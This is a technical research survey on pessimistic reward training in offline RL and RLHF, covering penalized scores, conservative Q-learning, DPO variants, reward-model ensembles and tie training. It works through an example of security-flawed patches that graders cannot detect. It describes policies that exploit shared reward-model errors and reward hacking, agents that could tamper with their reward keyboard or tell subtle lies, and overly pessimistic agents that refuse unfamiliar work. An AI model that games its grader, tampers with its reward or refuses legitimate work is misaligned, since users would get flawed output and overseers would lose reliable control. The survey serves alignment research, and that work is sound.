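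Take Γ = 1/√n, where n is the number of ratings. Output A has 1,000 ratings that average 0.70, and output B has 4 that average 0.80. The penalized scores are

- A: 0.70 − 1/√1000 ≈ 0.67
- B: 0.80 − 1/√4 = 0.30

so the rule picks A. If B's average stayed at 0.80, B would overtake A at 58 ratings. B may well be the better output even now, and the rule accepts that loss in exchange for protection against lucky averages.

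The result depends on the size of the penalty, c/√n. B wins whenever c is below about 0.21. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which applies pessimism to medical treatment plans, calls this constant crucial because too small a value fails to protect where data are scarce, and too large a value over-penalizes actions that the data cover well. For independent ratings between 0 and 1, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees that with c = 1, the penalty exceeds the error in any one output's average rating at least 73% of the time. Raising that guarantee to 95% requires a c of about 1.36.

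A short proof shows what the rule achieves. Let a* be the truly best output, â the one the rule picks, and μ the true value. If every margin holds, then

μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ μ(a*) − [μ̂(â) − Γ(â)] ≤ μ(a*) − [μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*)] ≤ 2Γ(a*).

The first step holds because the chosen output is worth at least its penalized score, the second because no output has a higher penalized score, and the third because the estimate for a* is too low by at most Γ(a*).

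The loss therefore depends only on how well the data cover the best output. If A is best, the rule loses at most 0.06, however misleading the other outputs' ratings are. If B is best, the bound is 1.0, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues prove the same bound for tasks with many steps, where the margins add up along the best policy's path. When the data cover that path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. For a class of problems with linear structure, they also prove that no method can do much better with the same data.

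### Conservative Q-learning

Reliable margins are hard to compute for a neural network. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the penalty into the training of the value estimate instead. Their Q(s, a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. Training minimizes

α · ( E_μ[Q] − E_D[Q] ) + ½ · E_D[(Q − target)²].

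E_D averages over the actions in the dataset, and E_μ averages over the actions the current policy would take. The target is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of what follows, so the squared term fits Q to the data. The term with weight α lowers Q for actions the policy is likely to take and raises it for actions in the dataset. One practical version replaces E_μ[Q] with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum, which lowers the highest current estimates the most.

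For a task with a single step, such as writing one patch, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

Q(a) = r(a) − α · ( μ(a)/d(a) − 1 ),

where r(a) is the average recorded reward, μ(a) is the policy's probability of choosing a, and d(a) is the share of the dataset that a makes up. An output that the policy favors ten times as much as the dataset does loses 9α. An output that it favors half as much gains α/2.

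Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the policy's average estimated value is no higher than its true value, although estimates for single actions can still be too high. The α required shrinks with more data. Without the E_D[Q] term, every estimate is a lower bound, but the 2020 tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that this version underestimates too much. In simulated control tasks, conservative Q-learning often achieved two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods.

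### Pessimism in preference training

DPO, which trains directly on stored comparisons, also overrates outputs with little data. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a case with three possible answers, where the dataset covers a good answer thoroughly but includes a bad one only once. If the good answer is worth one point more, the rater still prefers the bad one 27% of the time under the usual choice model. When that happens, DPO overfits to that single comparison. They prove that in some cases DPO and several of its variants lose more than 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, with probability at least about 10%, however large the dataset is. This can happen even when the trained policy stays close to the initial model, so a KL penalty is not pessimistic enough.

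A good answer with few ratings can also lose its comparisons by chance, and training then makes a good initial model worse. Pessimism about rare answers does not fix this, because it would mark down the good answer too. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore combine a pessimistic reward with labels that they adjust during training, so that untrustworthy comparisons gradually lose their influence. Their method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers.

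Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, get their pessimism from disagreement. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one DPO-like policy on each. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, and rescales the results to sum to one. Leaving out a correction for each policy's baseline, it works like this:

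| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 45% | 45% | 75% |
| Y | 40% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Z | 10% | 50% | 10% | 17% |

Answer X wins because both policies support it. If the policies agree on almost nothing, sampling an answer takes a long time. Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could then reply "I do not know".

The amount of data PEPO needs provably depends on how well the dataset covers the policy one hopes to match, π*. For one prompt, coverage is measured by the sum over answers of π*(a)²/d(a), where d(a) is the answer's share of the dataset and lower values mean better coverage. If π* always gives the same answer, the measure is 2 when that answer makes up half of the dataset and 100 when it makes up 1%. The guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the largest value of this measure over all policies. A single answer that makes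 up a thousandth of the data raises that value to at least 1,000, even if no good policy would ever give that answer.

The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, each treated separately. In experiments with language models, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and leveled off. PEPO's win rate peaked at 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral. Two earlier pessimistic variants of DPO peaked at 70.7% and 69.7% with Llama, and 82.8% and 72.4% with Mistral. Splitting the data into too many subsets made PEPO worse with two of the models, since each policy then learned from less data.

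### A thousand favorable ratings of a flawed patch

Now suppose 1,000 raters score patches that contain a security flaw none of them can see, and the ratings average 0.95. The penalty is 0.03, so the penalized score is 0.92, well above that of output A. Another 9,000 ratings like these would shrink the penalty to 0.01 and raise the score to 0.94, even though each such patch still does its users 20 points of harm.

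The margin Γ measures how far the average rating might be from the average that unlimited ratings would give, but not how far that second average is from the patch's real worth. The proof above needs every estimate to lie within Γ of the true value, so Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the task's real reward function. If the rewards reflect apparent worth instead, the theorem guarantees only that the policy's apparent worth is close to the highest possible.

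The other methods have the same gap. Conservative Q-learning hardly penalizes flawed patches if they are common in the dataset. In PEPO, the policies learn from different comparisons, but if none of the raters can see the flaws, all the policies favor the same flawed patches, and taking the lowest probability changes little. The benchmark results above cannot reveal this problem, because the judge also scores answers by how they look.

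This kind of pessimism is still useful in reward training because optimization pushes policies toward unusual outputs that no grader has rated, and a penalty for unfamiliarity discourages those outputs. But when the data cover an unclear class well, the penalty is small, and the method comes close to rewarding appearance.

### The worst reward function that fits the grades

A stronger rule starts from the set C of all reward functions that are compatible with the grades, and chooses the policy whose worst case over that set is best:

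maximize over π the minimum over R in C of E_π[R].

E_π[R] is the average reward policy π earns if R is the true reward function. More ratings of the same kind do not shrink C, so this rule stays just as conservative when raters repeat the same mistake.

For a perfectly unclear class, however, the rule treats every member as bad. Let U be such a class, in which each output is really worth either +1 or −20 and the grades would be the same in both cases. Then C includes a function that assigns −20 to every member of U, and no function in C assigns less. If the other outputs have known values, the worst case for any policy is

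−20 · π(U) + (what the policy earns outside U).

Each member of U therefore counts as −20, and the best policy avoids the class if it has any better alternative, such as writing nothing, which scores 0. In the running example, this discards 90 good patches along with the 10 flawed ones and improves the batch's total from −110 to 0. But if only one patch in 100 were flawed, the batch would be worth 99 − 20 = +79, and the rule would still discard it.

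Knowing what fraction of the patches is flawed helps a little. If exactly 10 of the 100 are flawed, C no longer includes the function that marks them all as bad. A policy that always writes the same patch still has a worst case of −20, because that patch could be one of the ten. A policy that picks uniformly at random among all 100 has an expected reward of −1.1, whichever ten are flawed.

Whether to plan for the worst case depends on where the outputs come from. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives one good reason to do so, which is that something is optimizing against you. If ten smart people check the proposals of an AI with bad goals, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss. Reward training can have a similar effect even if the AI has no bad goals. In the digit-copying experiment, an average measured before training would have been far too optimistic, because the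 bad share grew during training. If the outputs come from a source that does not adapt to the grader, the measured average is a better guide, and planning for the worst case wastes good work.

### What can divide the class

To keep some of the good outputs, the trainer has to shrink C or change what the rule compares.

One way is to add trusted data. If audits show that patches 1 to 20 are sound, every function in C must give them +1. A function in C can still give each of the other 80 −20, unless the trainer assumes that similar patches have similar worth. The audits then provide evidence about the other patches, but only to the extent that the trainer's measure of similarity reflects what makes a patch flawed.

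A preference for simple reward functions helps only when combined with the audits. Without them, "every accepted patch is bad" is just as simple as "every accepted patch is good". With them, the pessimistic function becomes "patches 1 to 20 are good and all others are bad", which needs a list of exceptions. A trainer who excludes complicated functions can rule it out, unless the 20 audited patches share some feature that lets a simple rule pick them out.

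The trainer can also score the policy relative to a reference policy π_ref, by maximizing the minimum of E_π[R] − E_ref[R]. Suppose both policies write only patches from U, and let B be the set of flawed ones. The difference is then

−21 · ( π(B) − π_ref(B) ).

In the worst case, B is exactly the set of patches that the new policy writes more often than the reference does. Any departure from the reference therefore scores below 0 in the worst case, so the best policy copies the reference exactly and scores 0. Writing nothing has a worst-case score of −1, because the reference's patches might all be good.

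This rule avoids paralysis, but like the KL penalty, it can keep whatever share of bad outputs the reference has. If the reference is a group of careful programmers, the result could be quite good.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent that can turn to a trusted mentor, for example a human. The agent has a large collection of world-models, which predict observations and rewards from actions. It assigns each a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step:

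1. It keeps the most probable world-models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among the models it kept.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

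Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. With high probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. While E has not happened, this model predicts everything as well as the true one, so no evidence counts against it. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps this model in its set. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero,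 and the agent either prefers another plan or asks the mentor. The probability of success is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

where w_E is the initial probability of that model. If w_E is 0.001, then β = 0.9999 guarantees at least 90%, while β = 0.999 guarantees nothing. An event that takes a long description would usually start with a lower probability, and preventing it then takes more pessimism.

Nobody has to define E in advance or notice when it happens, as long as the world-models are rich enough to represent it. The result is therefore relevant to hidden flaws, but it protects only against flaws without precedent. If the record already contains ten flawed patches that earned reward, they refute the model that predicts zero reward after the first flaw, and the agent may write an eleventh. The mentor's behavior divides the class here, so a mentor who overlooks timing attacks offers no protection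 against them.

The agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of world-models. The performance results do not bound how long the agent takes to match its mentor. All the proofs assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers.

In an appendix, Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to tampering with rewards. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one world-model, reward is the typed number. In another, it is the operator's satisfaction. Both fit all past data. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models scores this plan by the lower of the values the two models give it, which is presumably small. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and do not consider the matter settled.

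### An adversary that invents world-models

A later LessWrong post, *safety cases for pessimism*, by someone who also worked on the mentor result, proposes a version that could run on neural networks. One network, the adversary, learns a world-model that must fit the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. Within that limit, training pushes it to predict low rewards. The agent then trains inside this world-model. Allowing a looser fit makes the agent more pessimistic.

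The post uses this setup to argue that the agent would not lie. The trainer first collects data in which every lie received the lowest possible reward. One world-model that fits these data gives that reward only to lies that people recognize, and another gives it to all lies. Even if the first is more likely, the adversary can choose the second, so lying has the lowest possible value in training. This includes subtle lies that no person has encountered, because the agent can try them inside the world-model.

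This addresses the collapse described above. The grader cannot tell a subtle lie from the truth, but the reward functions being considered depend on the statement itself, not just on how it looks. The data are consistent with a reward function that punishes all lies but not with one that punishes all true statements, so pessimism can lower the reward for lies without lowering it for everything else.

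The argument depends heavily on the data, though. The post calls it "easy enough" to provide data in which lying is always punished, but that requires leaving out every lie that fooled the grader. If the data includes subtle lies that earned full reward, a world-model that punishes all lies no longer fits it, and the adversary may have to choose one that punishes only recognizable lies. The ten flawed patches that each earned +1 would cause the same problem if included. A trainer using this method on code should keep accepted patches out of the data until someone has checked them thoroughly. Unfamiliar kinds of true statements are also at risk, because the adversary can invent a plausible reason to punish them too.

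The post applies the same idea to the puzzle of eliciting latent knowledge. A camera watches a diamond, but a clever thief can fool the camera. The aim is to train a "reporter", a network that reads an AI system's internal state and reports whether the diamond is still there. A reporter that only predicts what a person watching the video would say may fit the training data as well as an honest one. The post suggests training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This works if at least one is honest, but each added reporter makes a false alarm more likely. If ten reporters each give a false alarm 5% of the time, independently, at least one of them will do so about 40% of the time.

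The post admits that pessimism can paralyze. If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent cannot act. It suggests three ways to reduce this cost:

- Add data showing that certain actions turned out fine.
- Be pessimistic only about selected questions, such as "Am I telling a lie right now?", and use ordinary averages for everything else.
- Make bad world-models more complex, so that a milder degree of pessimism excludes them.

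Being selective looks like the most practical of these approaches, but it requires the trainer to name the danger in advance, which Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not require. One commenter compared the proposal to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, and wasn't sure how much it would advance safety rather than capabilities.

The post also argues that an overly pessimistic agent would fail gracefully rather than catastrophically. That seems right for a single agent that stops working. But a company whose coding model refuses most unfamiliar tasks has a strong reason to make it less pessimistic, and doing so would raise the model's score on a benchmark that grades patches by appearance.

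## Can a reward model's own uncertainty show which outputs to distrust?

A pessimistic trainer needs to know how wrong each score might be, but an ordinary reward model returns only one number for each output, whether thousands of similar ratings support it or none do. Researchers have found several ways to estimate this error from the reward model itself. These estimates catch mistakes that differ from one reward model to the next, which are common, but miss mistakes that every reward model learns from the same ratings. Hidden flaws in an unclear class mostly cause the second kind of mistake.

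### Measuring doubt

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to small preference datasets and partly to randomness in training.

The simplest way to measure a reward model's uncertainty is to train several reward models separately, called an ensemble, and see how much their scores for the same output differ. Some methods take less compute because they need only one model. Dropout switches off a small random part of the network, scores the output, and repeats this several times to see how much the score varies. A Bayesian last layer treats the weights in the network's last layer as uncertain and computes a mean and a variance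 for each score.

Another approach is to calculate a confidence interval for the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) does this with a model that also estimates how reliable different raters are. The method picks the candidate answer with the highest lower confidence bound, as in offline learning.

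### Combining an ensemble's scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, R_k of an ensemble into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Averaging the ensemble's scores is not pessimistic, because one member that badly overrates an output can still raise the reward. Using the lowest score avoids this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the output, but then a single member that underrates it can set the reward.

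All members need a common zero point, because comparisons fix each model's scores only up to an added constant for each prompt. If one member's scores run two points below the others', that member will nearly always give the lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

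Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They had it label the training pairs, and in some runs they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the pairs. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean reward eventually made outputs worse, but using either of the two pessimistic rules prevented this.

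In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

This setup favors ensembles. The labels contained only random mistakes, so the members' errors came mostly from limited data, limited model size and chance. The gold model was correct by definition, so no bad output could look good to the labeler.

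### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution p over the rewards an output might deserve. An imaginary adversary then swaps p for another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays τ times the KL divergence of Q from p:

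score = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/τ)] and define Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/τ)/Z, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) = τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − τ · log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and KL(Q ‖ Q*) is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise. The adversary therefore picks Q*, and

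score = −τ · log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), so the score is μ − σ²/(2τ). This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). When τ is very large, the adversary barely changes p, so the score is close to the mean. For an ensemble, the score approaches the lowest member's score as τ approaches zero.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an output 0.8 and two score it −1. The mean is 0.44.

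| τ | Exact robust score | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.15 |

At τ = 0.1, the Gaussian version falls below −1, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because little about a distribution beyond its mean and variance can be estimated from so few members. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

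They set τ equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty to leave one fewer constant to tune. They acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not be equal, so the resulting λ is a convenient default, not a mathematical requirement. Uncertainty does not always call for a lower score. Their Bayesian derivation has no adversary and gives +τ · log E_p[exp(r/τ)], which rises with uncertainty. The pessimism comes entirely from the decision to guard against a bad case. The paper reports no experiments testing how well the default works.

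Even a perfectly accurate distribution would not distinguish the flawed patches from the good ones in the running example. It would give every accepted patch a 90% chance of being worth +1 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. At τ = 10, each of the 100 patches would get a robust score of about −4.4. If only 4% were flawed, the batch would be worth +16 in total, but each patch would still score about −1.5, so training would discourage work that benefits users.

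### Giving doubtful scores less influence

A trainer can also leave the reward unchanged and reduce its effect on the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why GRPO might need this. A reward model scores four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful answer gets 8.0, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords gets 20.0. Since the group mean is 9.0, the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66.

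Their method, UARM, has three steps:

1. The reward model predicts a series of quantiles, which are values that the true rating should fall below with a given probability. The median serves as the reward.
2. On held-out ratings, a procedure called conformal prediction finds how many neighboring quantile gaps an interval must span to contain 90% of the actual ratings. The same coverage then holds on average for new outputs, provided they come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.
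3. The trainer converts the width of each output's interval into a noise variance vᵢ and shrinks its advantage accordingly:

Aᵢ = S/(S + vᵢ) · (rᵢ − group mean)/√S.

Here S is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. A wide interval makes the first factor small, so the padded answer has little influence. But the group mean still includes the padded answer's score of 20.0, so the useful answer falls below the mean and gets a negative advantage.

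Pan and colleagues tested how well each method predicts ratings for the half of the test answers it is most confident about. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Ordinary reward model, random half | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

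Each method selected its own half, so the comparison isn't exact. These results measure only prediction, although Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work. Those tests matter because training moves the policy away from the outputs used for calibration.

Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty for each output by the variance of its reward, which keeps outputs with uncertain rewards near their original probability. In a simulated choice among three options, ordinary optimization had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for their method. The simulation assumed that every error is random and that the trainer knows its variance.

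Neither method helps with the flawed patch that 1,000 raters approved. An interval that predicts ratings should be narrow and close to the raters' high average, and low variance lets the policy move freely toward the patch.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

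1. For each prompt, draw n outputs from a base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower the scores of these winners relative to outputs from a reference policy, while still predicting the human choices in the dataset.

The second step minimizes

(average score of the winners − average score of the reference outputs) + β · prediction error.

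The first part searches for overrated outputs and lowers their scores. The second keeps the reward model from lowering every score by requiring the scores to still fit people's preferences between outputs.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with a billion parameters. Another language model compared the summaries with human-written ones. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning gave these win rates:

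| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

PET prevented the collapse that the ordinary reward model caused without a KL penalty. But it was only 0.6 points better than the ordinary model with the penalty, so on this task its main benefit was making the penalty unnecessary. It did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was available, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

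The prediction term penalizes PET for lowering the scores of an unclear class. Reviewers prefer patches that pass the tests to patches that fail, whether or not the passing ones hide a flaw. If PET lowered the scores of all passing patches, it would predict these choices less accurately, so the term helps keep the scores of flawed patches high along with those of good ones.

### When every member makes the same mistake

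Suppose five reward models score two patches. One has a hidden flaw but a familiar style, while the other is sound but unusual.

| Patch | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, familiar | 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Good, unusual | 0.65, 0.70, 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The ensemble members give the flawed patch similar scores, so a penalty for disagreement barely lowers its reward. Under both pessimistic rules, the good patch no longer scores higher than the flawed one. Adding more members of the same kind would improve the variance estimate but would not change this result.

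According to the theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, an output that scores below the policy's initial average reward generally doesn't gain probability, so scoring it too low usually does no harm unless it is one of the best outputs. An original and correct solution to a hard problem may be one of these.

Eisenstein and colleagues found shared mistakes in real reward models. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models for every task and size. They then trained policies on ensembles of five and found five ways in which the policies exploited errors that all the members shared:

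- Assistants trained for helpfulness put about half of their answers in list form. In the human preference data, only about 8% of answers had that form.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries also copied much more text from the original posts.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

Some of these habits exaggerate a slight tendency in the human ratings. For example, raters preferred slightly longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference far beyond the lengths in its training data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization can take the policy.

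A rater shown a summary twice the usual length might well object, so new ratings could correct that mistake. The flawed patch is a harder case because reviewers who can't see the security hole would misjudge the patch again.

These results also explain why Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic than Coste and colleagues, who reported that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Ensembles work well against the independent errors in Coste's setup, but human ratings also contain patterns that every model in the ensemble learns to overvalue.

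### What makes disagreement useful

Ensembles of reward models help more when their members differ in pretraining than when they differ only in fine-tuning. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization test, best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and ensembles that differed in pretraining reached 90%. Reward models with different pretraining ranked a different output first among 16 candidates more than half the time, although their accuracy on ordinary test data was almost the same. On factual summaries, where a short answer was an easy way to score well, all ensembles gained little.

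The same caution applies to the model that evaluates the trained policy. A larger reward model trained on the same ratings detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those ratings.

All of these ensembles learned from the same human ratings for each task, so the experiments did not measure the benefit of giving members different information. That benefit should be larger for hidden flaws. Suppose a sixth reward model also reads a security scanner's report and gives the flawed patch −1. The mean falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and the lowest score falls to −1, but the median stays at 0.80. A trainer who adds a better-informed member therefore needs to combine the scores in a way that doesn't let the other five outvote it.

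Unlike a hurried reviewer, a reward model reads the whole patch, and pretraining may have taught it that some of the lines the reviewer skipped are risky. But if the reviewers' ratings never reflected the flaw in those lines, fine-tuning doesn't train the reward model to penalize it. The model may still score two such patches differently because of their comments, length or variable names.

### Small differences between equal outputs

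GRPO can turn meaningless differences in reward into strong training signals. Suppose a reward model scores four of eight patches 0.801 and the other four 0.799. The mean is 0.800 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be just as large if four patches had passed with reward 1 and four had failed with reward 0.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model can give two correct answers very different scores. On a prompt asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, the reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who did not win, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

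"Specificity" here means the probability that two equally good outputs get scores within a tolerance ε of each other. A reward model can rank perfectly and still have low specificity. Suppose quality levels are one point apart, and irrelevant features shift each score by up to half a point either way, with all shifts equally likely. Better outputs then always score higher than worse ones, but two equally good outputs score within ε of each other with probability only ε(2 − ε), which is 19% at ε = 0.1.

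One remedy scores each output four times with dropout to estimate how uncertain its score is. It then groups outputs whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other, and replaces each score with its group's rank. This slowed GRPO training by about 15%. On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, it raised the specificity of the reward model Skywork V1 from 42.4% to 52.5%, but lowered the rate at which the model clearly ranked correct answers above wrong ones from 99.2% to 97.4%. Another reward model, GRM, gained more specificity (41.4% to 78.5%), but its ranking rate fell further (97.0% to 82.6%).

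To see how this affects a policy, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of comparisons. In 80% of them, only one answer followed the instructions. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw scores first became more accurate, then got worse as they hedged more. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved accuracy.

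They also tested four existing reward models on three benchmarks, with two strengths of KL penalty. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses. But with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average score on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of the three runs broke down. One of the largest gains was with ArmoRM and the stronger penalty. Training without grouping lowered the model's MATH score from 47.2 to 20.8, while training with grouping left it at 45.1.

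For an unclear class, grouping keeps comment style and other incidental features from determining which patches training reinforces. But good and flawed patches in the same group still earn the same reward, so the share of flawed patches can grow. Grouping can also erase a weak but real signal. If pretraining led the reward model to score insecure patches slightly lower, grouping might remove the trainer's only warning.

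### Training on ties

Reward models rarely learn that two outputs are equally good, because developers often delete ties from the data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a typical pipeline that removes every pair with equal scores before training. The video generation study *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the standard loss often puts sizeable gaps between the scores of tied outputs. The paper's alternative loss treats a tie as a third outcome and moves those scores closer together.

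Keeping the ties may not help much. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens in small puzzle environments, compared deleting ties with labeling them as 50–50. The effects were small, inconsistent across three puzzles, and mostly within the margin of error.

Moya, Semendinger, Lin and Thornley proposed a more deliberate use of ties earlier in 2026. In their method, tie training, the developer adds pairs of equally good outputs that differ in some irrelevant feature, and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why this works for DPO. If m is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two outputs, the average loss on a tie is

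−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The derivative of the loss on a tie is ½ · tanh(m/2), so training pushes m toward zero. The derivative is 0.38 at m = 2 and 0.05 at m = 0.2. Training on a tie therefore corrects the model most when it has a strong preference it shouldn't have. More data of the original kind would not remove that preference if the irrelevant feature tends to accompany good outputs, because the feature then predicts which output people choose.

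Moya and colleagues also show how to use fewer ties. Their method that needs the least compute picks the pairs where the current model's preference is strongest. Under simplifying assumptions about how the pairs differ, this is expected to reduce reliance on irrelevant features more than any other method that uses only those preferences. In their experiments, which included large language models, targeted selection reduced this reliance about as much as random selection did, but used fewer ties.

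Tie training requires the developer to know that the two outputs are equally good. A developer can safely create ties by renaming variables in a patch or rewording its comments. But if reviewers call two patches equal only because they can't see the security hole in one of them, training on that tie teaches the model that the hole doesn't matter. This would weaken any slight preference for secure code that the model had from pretraining, and more effective training would weaken it further.

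## What happens if the whole class of unclear outputs is penalized?

A trainer who cannot separate good outputs from harmful ones can give them all a low reward. An output then earns a high reward only if someone can show that it is good. In the running example, this raises the batch's value from −110 to 0, but users lose nine good patches for every flawed one they avoid.

Planning for the worst reward function that fits the grades gave the same result, but a class penalty is much simpler to apply because it needs only a boundary around the class and a penalty size. The hard parts are choosing the boundary and predicting what the policy will write instead.

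### Low compared with what?

Under GRPO, a low reward discourages an output only if other outputs in its group earn more. In the earlier group of eight patches, five pass the tests and three fail. The passing patches are unclear because nobody can show that they are sound. Suppose the trainer therefore lowers their reward from 1 to 0, and lowers the reward for failing patches from 0 to −1. The advantages are still +0.77 for passing patches and −1.29 for failing ones, so training reinforces the unclear patches as before. If both kinds get 0, the group's rewards don't change the policy, so training no longer encourages it to pass the tests. If the unclear patches get −1 and the failing ones 0, the failing ones get an advantage of +1.29, and the policy learns to write patches that visibly fail.

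The penalty works as intended only if the group also contains something the trainer would prefer, such as a patch with convincing evidence or no patch at all. If one patch in a group of eight earns 1 for its evidence and the other seven earn 0, that patch gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. But if the policy supplies such evidence once in 100 attempts, only about 8% of groups will contain it, and if it does so once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 0.1% will. The trainer may therefore have to teach the policy to supply evidence before penalizing patches that lack it.

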